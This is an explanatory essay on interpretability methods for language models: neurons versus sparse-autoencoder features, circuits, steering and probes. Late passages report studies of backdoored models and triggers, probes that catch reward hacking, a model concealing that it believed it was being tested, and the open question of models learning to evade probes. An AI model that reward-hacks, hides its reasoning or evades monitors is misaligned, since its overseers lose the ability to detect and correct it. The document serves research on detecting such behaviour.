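If superposition is why neurons are unreadable, a researcher needs to find the hidden directions. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a few active features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activities of all the neurons in a layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

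x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of one feature. The autoencoder calculates each f as a weighted sum of the neurons' activities plus an offset, and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Training adjusts the directions, weights and offsets to make this quantity as small as possible, on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

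The first part is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything.

When feature 2 is active in the toy network, a dictionary that contains the three true directions can copy the activity perfectly with one feature at strength 1, giving a penalty of λ. A dictionary built from the neurons' axes would need two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, giving a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours the true directions.

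Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders, each with between 512 and 131,072 features, on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons. They focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features and found these features much easier to interpret than the neurons. They left open whether a model is really made of such features or they are just a convenient description.

They had also tried to build networks with readable neurons from the start, by allowing very few to be active at once, and had given up. They explained the failure with an imaginary network with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always gives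 two tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce the loss would therefore give the neuron two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.

This is a good argument against perfectly readable neurons in so small a network, but architecture can do more to make neurons readable than it implies. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP blocks keep only their strongest activations. Its neurons were highly monosemantic, with an automated interpretability score of 0.866, and moderately wider layers could offset the loss in performance.

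Autoencoders have a problem too, because their copies of a network's activity evidently leave out something important. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity in a language model with an autoencoder's copy usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questioned the assumption that a concept is a direction. Hewitt found a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated one. Neither could happen in the toy network, where a larger amount of a feature is still the same feature. Hewitt searched specifically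 for directions with this effect, so the results don't show that a model normally uses them, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave simply. But the results mean that an autoencoder's features need testing in the same way as neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

By 2025, most researchers who traced computations inside language models no longer seriously considered using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was justified.

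The team tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model made by Meta. Given "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team paired each sentence with one whose subject had the opposite number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two sentences by the effect that a small change in its activity would have on the choice of verb. The neurons with the highest scores formed the circuit.

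To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activity, so that only the circuit could respond to the sentence. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_whole − m_none)

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. The team measured it with only the circuit working, with no neurons working (m_none), and with the whole model intact. If these scores were 4.6, 1 and 5, the faithfulness would be 0.9. The team also disabled the circuit and left everything else working, which should bring the score down to m_none if the circuit contains all the neurons that matter.

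About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features needed about as many parts to do equally well.

Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. The first was that researchers had usually measured the output of the MLP block, which sums the neurons' contributions, instead of the activity of individual neurons. Measuring the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the method used to score the neurons, and a better one closed the rest of the gap.

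Arora and colleagues then asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Dallas, for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group, however, did not change its top answer. Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

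The experiments on the Texas neurons are convincing because they changed the answer in ways the descriptions predicted. But a person chose the 23, and most of the other 234 have no role in the explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Features that turn out to be neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP block does to its input. Many of the learned features were individual neurons, with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. This suggests that neurons are meaningful parts of the network, because the transcoders could have learned other features instead. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like features accounted for between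 58% and 83% of all feature activity, but early layers had few of them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. Features that reflect something real in the model ought to appear both times, and they concluded that only the neuron-like features did so consistently. Their counts make this less clear for large dictionaries. With 32,000 features, 78% of those that reappeared matched a neuron, but this share fell to 48% with a million features, leaving more than 11,000 that reappeared without matching any neuron.

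Neurons also did worse on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the learned feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked which text activated each most strongly. The feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features at their strongest activations, but considerably harder across their full range of activations. Much of the later disagreement depends on whether to include weaker activations when judging how interpretable a neuron is.

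### One main job

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes much further, arguing that the evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata helped to discover that evidence in 2019 and 2020, and now works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

In most recent language models, a neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two can have different meanings. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron as two "poles". In preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

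Cammarata notes that these numbers depend on how much of a neuron's activity a researcher counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. It counts as a Titanic neuron if the researcher looks only at strong activity, and as something vaguer otherwise. The share also depends on the layer and on how concepts are counted, for example whether the same idiom in two languages is one concept or two. Cammarata regards the 90% as a rough indication, included because early readers wanted a number.

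The studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure a change in neural networks. The comparison would be more informative if people who didn't know the hypothesis had rated the same neurons under both sets of rules.

Cammarata explains the offshoots by how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and says it accounts for most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains. If a neuron's meanings grow out of each other, knowing one is a useful clue to the others, whereas under superposition it reveals almost nothing about them, since they share the neuron only because they rarely interfere.

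Such interpretations can be too generous, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two concepts after the fact. Watching a neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did, is a much better test than finding a plausible link in the finished network.

### The old evidence again

The 2020 work also described a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the car feature was never stored there, and the apparent superposition was ordinary generalisation. It was the only such circuit the team had shown, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

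Cammarata blames the general messiness of Inception v1 on its design, which made the later layers overflow, and on the weak tools of the time. Cammarata then retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and the amount of training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead the neurons became coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But it comes from an image network, and the toy calculation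 shows that superposition is only worthwhile when features are rare. Rare features are probably more common in text than in a fixed set of photograph categories.

The older view persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which also appeared in October and calls polysemanticity a pervasive challenge in the most advanced models.

### Keeping the strongest neurons

The technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

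For every token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. This is a larger effect than it sounds, because in the power law used as an example earlier, where a model ten times larger has 10% less loss, such a rise would undo the benefit of nearly doubling the model's size. The weak activity does something, although far less than its share of the neurons would suggest.

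Tigges and colleagues then grouped the occasions when each neuron was strongly active, according to which neurons had activated it and how later parts of the network had used its output. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered much more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role involving tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

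Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A separate model that saw only the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description like "Colorado" excludes most random text even if it is wrong about the details. A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token, then replaced the real activity with the predictions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This is a strong result for a sentence or two of English, but it applies to strong activity, and the remaining 27% could add up if somebody replaced thousands of neurons at once.

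The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such results depend on the text used to get them. People want to understand language models largely because the models may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This standard seems right to me, and it applies equally to autoencoders.

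### What a neuron adds

All of these audits began with what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for text about the author of the Gospel of John. These subjects are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". The automatic description of the neuron, which covers only its inputs, doesn't mention the name.

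Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a tool for finding which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that some positions are noisy enough to distort the average, so the lens's readings need checking. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers.

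They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a percentage of poles, so the two figures measure different things. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of a model.

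To make the model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, so there is no single neuron for who wrote the fourth Gospel. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons and still be interpretable, unlike in superposition, where the individual neurons would make no sense.

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each layer has 14,336 neurons, but they all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. On this view, the example of three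 features in two neurons describes the residual stream better than the neurons themselves.

### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured how few neurons a single model needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, inneratom-ai found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

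The share fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to support Goodfire. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, though by less:

| Model family | Weights | Neurons needed per token |
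|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also questions the original figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it unchanged when they removed weak activity. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they reported. inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% by ranking all the active neurons together.

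A router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert only text about chemistry, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. But inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

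This is consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable. A larger model may need more neurons because it takes more into account, and each could still have one main job. The reply is a stronger objection to the hope that readable neurons would make a large model easy to understand, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, and many of the neurons will affect each other. A promised follow-up will test the 90% figure directly.

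### Readable parts and an unexplained whole

One way to reduce the number of parts is to find groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying their functions in advance. For each of 10 million pieces of text, the team identified the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than by chance, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into groups.

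One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". On a sample of texts ending in "an", removing the six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average, from a starting point of 0.57. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are important for all kinds of text, and silencing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers changed the probability by only 0.08.

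Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect because the others compensated, so a researcher who silenced neurons one at a time would have missed the whole group.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons for jobs such as closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text, and multiplication. They measured how much of the model's behaviour these groups explain. On new text, 10.3% of predictions had at least one layer whose contribution a group could account for, and only 3.3% had at least 12 such layers out of the model's 32. Even these explanations are partial, because the attention blocks and the remaining layers keep running normally during the tests. Better methods would probably find more groups, but Shilov and colleagues think that some of the model's computations may not rely on small groups of neurons.

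Understanding the connections may be harder than understanding the neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections within their grammar circuits, they needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness on a task as simple as choosing between "is" and "are".

Many connections may also be meaningless. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect list of features would not solve this problem, because the features must still share the narrow residual stream. In the toy network, the directions for features 1 and 2 overlap by −0.5. Calculating the effect of one on the other would give a substantial negative connection, even if the two never occur together and the network has no use for that connection. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They trained a one-layer model to study them,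 hoping that researchers could eventually identify and remove them.

Researchers also lack a clear account of what they are looking for. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the hard part is deciding what counts as a circuit, and that people have treated this as a detail. Shilov and colleagues had to choose how many neurons to keep per layer, how large a group could be, and how much a prediction had to change. Other choices would have given somewhat different groups.

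For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models completely by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on describing what models do at several levels of abstraction and on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning.

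## Which level gives better prediction and control of language models?

People who disagree about what the true parts of a language model are can still compare their methods by results. A developer who wants to detect or stop a model helping someone plan an attack can try using a neuron, a learned feature or a pattern of overall activity. Reading what the model writes is becoming a less reliable alternative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

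### The case against starting with components

The best-known case for working from the top down is Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that it should get fewer resources, partly because of the nature of language models and partly because of the field's record.

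Language models have been compared to the weather and the brain, which also have a huge number of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain what a person does by adding up the contributions of neurons. A driver often can't say why one parking space seemed better than the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. A model's decision may likewise have no short series of steps that a person could follow.

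Their most specific evidence is that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. They infer that single components reveal far less than the organisation between them. This doesn't quite follow, because a component can contribute to a behaviour that survives its removal. The language model described earlier could do without any one of its six neurons for choosing a word after "an", but not without all six at once. The layer removals are a good argument against studying components one at a time, but not against tracing circuits, which involves studying the organisation between components.

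Bottom-up research has a record of failures that is hard to dismiss. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, but the group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

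Not all of this evidence counts against components. A saliency map describes the input and doesn't identify neurons or circuits, so its failure isn't evidence about them. The problem with BERT could also affect the essay's recommended alternative, because that method also depends on a chosen set of prompts. The Chinchilla result is the most damaging, because it suggests that even resource-intensive explanations may cover only part of what a model does.

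### Finding a direction

The alternative is representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers using this method look for a direction in the model's overall activity that represents a concept.

A researcher who is interested in honesty might start by asking a model the same questions with instructions to answer honestly or dishonestly. The next step is to record the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer for each answer. The simplest way to find the direction is then to subtract one average from the other:

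w = (average activity for honest answers) − (average activity for dishonest answers)

The researcher usually rescales w to a length of 1. To read the concept from new activity h, calculate h · w (multiply matching numbers and add the results). To steer the model, replace h with

h + αw

where α is the strength of the push, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

Suppose the stream had only two numbers. Two honest answers give (9, 5) and (1, −1), and two dishonest ones give (6, 9) and (−2, 3). Neither number separates the groups by itself. For example, the first is 9 or 1 for honest answers and 6 or −2 for dishonest ones. The honest average is (5, 2) and the dishonest average is (2, 6). Their difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives w = (0.6, −0.8). Projecting the activity onto w gives 1.4 for both honest answers and −3.6 for both dishonest ones. Adding 5w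 to the first dishonest answer changes (6, 9) to (9, 5), which is the activity of the first honest answer.

Activity in a real model consists of thousands of numbers, and the groups overlap, so researchers have refined the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes its own responses under good and malicious instructions. A simple classifier then learns the direction from the average activity of each response. The length of the push equals the average gap between the groups, which would be 5 in the example. The method can also check each token first and push only those on the wrong side of a threshold.

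None of this requires knowing what any single neuron does, but the researcher must know which concept to look for. The direction will also reflect any accidental difference between the two sets of prompts.

### Tracing one answer

The best case for components is circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. It is intended to reconstruct the steps between a particular prompt and the model's next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They use learned features as the components, but say that neurons could be used instead.

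The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that together imitate all of the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The team then substitutes these features for the neurons to get a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence.

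Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the team adjusts the replacement for each prompt. They add a correction wherever it differs from the original, and hold fixed which earlier tokens the attention blocks draw on. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but it could still reach that output in a different way, and the corrections have no interpretation.

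From this version the team draws an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is

(activity of the feature it comes from) × (weight of the connection)

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To take invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. The total is 3.2, and Texas accounts for 62.5% of it.

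The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Removing the less influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people then sort the features into groups by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

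The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed some shortcut reasoning that skipped the middle step. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named a different state capital. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

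They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than making the model fail, because almost any damage can do that, but very few changes would make it name the capital of the substituted state. Arora and colleagues later used neurons to study the same question in an open model, with the mixed success described earlier.

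Circuit tracing also let researchers predict how a line of verse might end before the model wrote it. Given a line that ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Researchers could affect the final word by changing these features at the line break, but not at other positions. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

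Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and say that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs can still reveal that a model plans a rhyme, but they are poorly suited to monitoring because a developer can't choose which prompts people will use to misuse the model.

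### A common test

In the same month, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, they had done worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a probe, which is a small, simple classifier trained on a model's activity with labelled examples. A developer who only wants to catch harmful requests would therefore have gained nothing from first using a sparse autoencoder to divide the activity into readable features.

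Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had already compared many methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to distinguish text that contained a concept from text that did not. The score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three:

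overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, as when a model repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
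| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference between averages beat autoencoders at both tasks, which favours the top-down approach. But the method from the paper that started representation engineering did not do well. This method finds the direction along which the differences between paired recordings vary most. Wu and colleagues paired the recordings at random, so many pairs came from two texts of the same kind and provided no useful contrast.

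Prompting controlled the models best, and it requires no knowledge of their internals. Its lead was larger in the larger model. Prompting's average score rose from about 0.71 with 2 billion weights to 1.07 with 9 billion, while the score for steering with the difference between averages stayed at 0.24. Both models are very small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the best models of 2026, but it gives no reason to expect steering through internals to catch up as models grow.

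The detection scores are less informative than they look, because a method that only counted words, without using the model, scored 0.914. The vocabulary of the artificial texts was evidently enough to identify the concepts. The autoencoders' low score was also largely due to how their features were labelled. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

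Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels can also help with steering. They matched autoencoder features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each set. These features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well overall than prompting.

This shows that AxBench underestimated autoencoders, but the comparison favours them. AxBench fixed the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept concepts for which they had found a good feature. They also took LoRA's score from the earlier, harder set of concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new set, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

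### Why a good detector can be a bad control

Although the linear probe was almost the best detector in AxBench, it steered worse than almost every other method. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose two numbers in a model's activity rise and fall with the formality of a text, and the first also rises by 1 when the text is about baseball. If n is the formality, the activity is (1 + n, n) for baseball and (n, n) for everything else. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly 1 for baseball and 0 otherwise, so a probe with the direction (1, −1) classifies every text correctly. But turning an ordinary text into one about baseball requires adding (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to baseball and is used in the probe only to cancel out the formality.

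Jørgensen and Hansen recognise this problem in autoencoders, which have one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activity. They steer with the second set.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Anthropic had shown that simple probes built from six questions could catch models with backdoors. Harabor and colleagues used the same questions to build a direction, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model won't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written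 answers.

### Neurons without any training

Every method in AxBench that uses the model's activity needs a trained dictionary or a set of examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's existing neurons could be used for the same tasks. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the text that activates them, their automatic descriptions, and what they contribute to the output.

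These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. So top-down methods detect harmful text better when good examples exist, but neurons are more attractive for a danger that nobody has collected examples of yet.

The result also makes the two approaches look more alike. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts. An autoencoder feature and a difference between averages are used in the same way once found, so the argument about steering is mostly about where to get the direction.

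Neurons have a clearer advantage for finding what has changed inside a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor to find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Someone who tested only the models' answers could have judged them safe.

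Results from single neurons can look more impressive than they are, however. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports the results of pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asking the model who it was. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron produced a reply that described it as a smallpox virus. But the pushes were large, up to 1.25 times as long as the typical activity of the whole residual stream. The project used only one question, and about a third of the replies to strong pushes changed when the same calculation ran in a different batch. Without a comparison with random pushes of the same length, it is hard to say how much the replies reveal about the neurons.

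### Using the activity as a whole

Developers already use the top-down approach to detect misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes probes as a practical part of the safety systems of leading models. It adds that the two systems it covers were built to counter misuse by people, and don't address whether a model could learn during training to evade a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can also detect a model cheating to earn a reward, known as reward hacking, as it happens. Goodfire also made much of the recent case for neurons, so it evidently doesn't regard the two approaches as rivals.

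A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by translating a model's activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns the activity, a list of numbers, into a written description, and a second copy is trained to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

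Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the method's descriptions did better than those without. The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards recovering the numbers regardless of whether the statements are true. The team therefore confirmed its findings with other methods. Even so, it had learned something important about the model without identifying a neuron or a circuit.

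Directions can also improve a model's abilities. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, much better at mathematics by editing its weights without training it. Some commentators saw this as a sign that AI could now rewrite networks directly. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit was a form of steering. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself, so Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and calculated a direction from the contrast. If x is the activity of the neurons in a block and W is the table of their output weights, an edit of this kind changes the block's output from Wx to

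Wx + v(u · x)

where v is the fixed direction and u · x determines how hard to push. ZhiW and three colleagues improved the result further by training u.

In terms of neurons, the same edit adds uᵢ times v to the output vector of every neuron i in the block. Researchers would have been unlikely to find it by considering those changes one neuron at a time.

### What successful steering shows

Changing a model's behaviour in the intended way by pushing along a direction shows that the direction can affect the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppose later layers respond only to the first number in a two-number stream. Pushing along (0.6, −0.8) then has the same effect on them as pushing along (0.6, 0.8), although the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. An experimenter could give either direction the same label and steer the model equally well.

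Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, and people can do it without knowing how a model works. A high steering score is therefore weak evidence of understanding, although control is valuable in itself.

Precise control of a component is somewhat better evidence when it tests a particular mechanism. Researchers at Anthropic investigated why models give wrong answers when something in the prompt suggests harm. They traced the errors to features for harm and refusal, which together stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. The explanation identified which part to change and why changing it should help.

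Looking at what activates a feature is often not enough to tell which outputs it affects. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seem to stand for green. Both were active when the team asked a model the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from green to red. The first was connected to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, so the team also asked for the code for green. When they suppressed the first feature, the model gave the code for blue.

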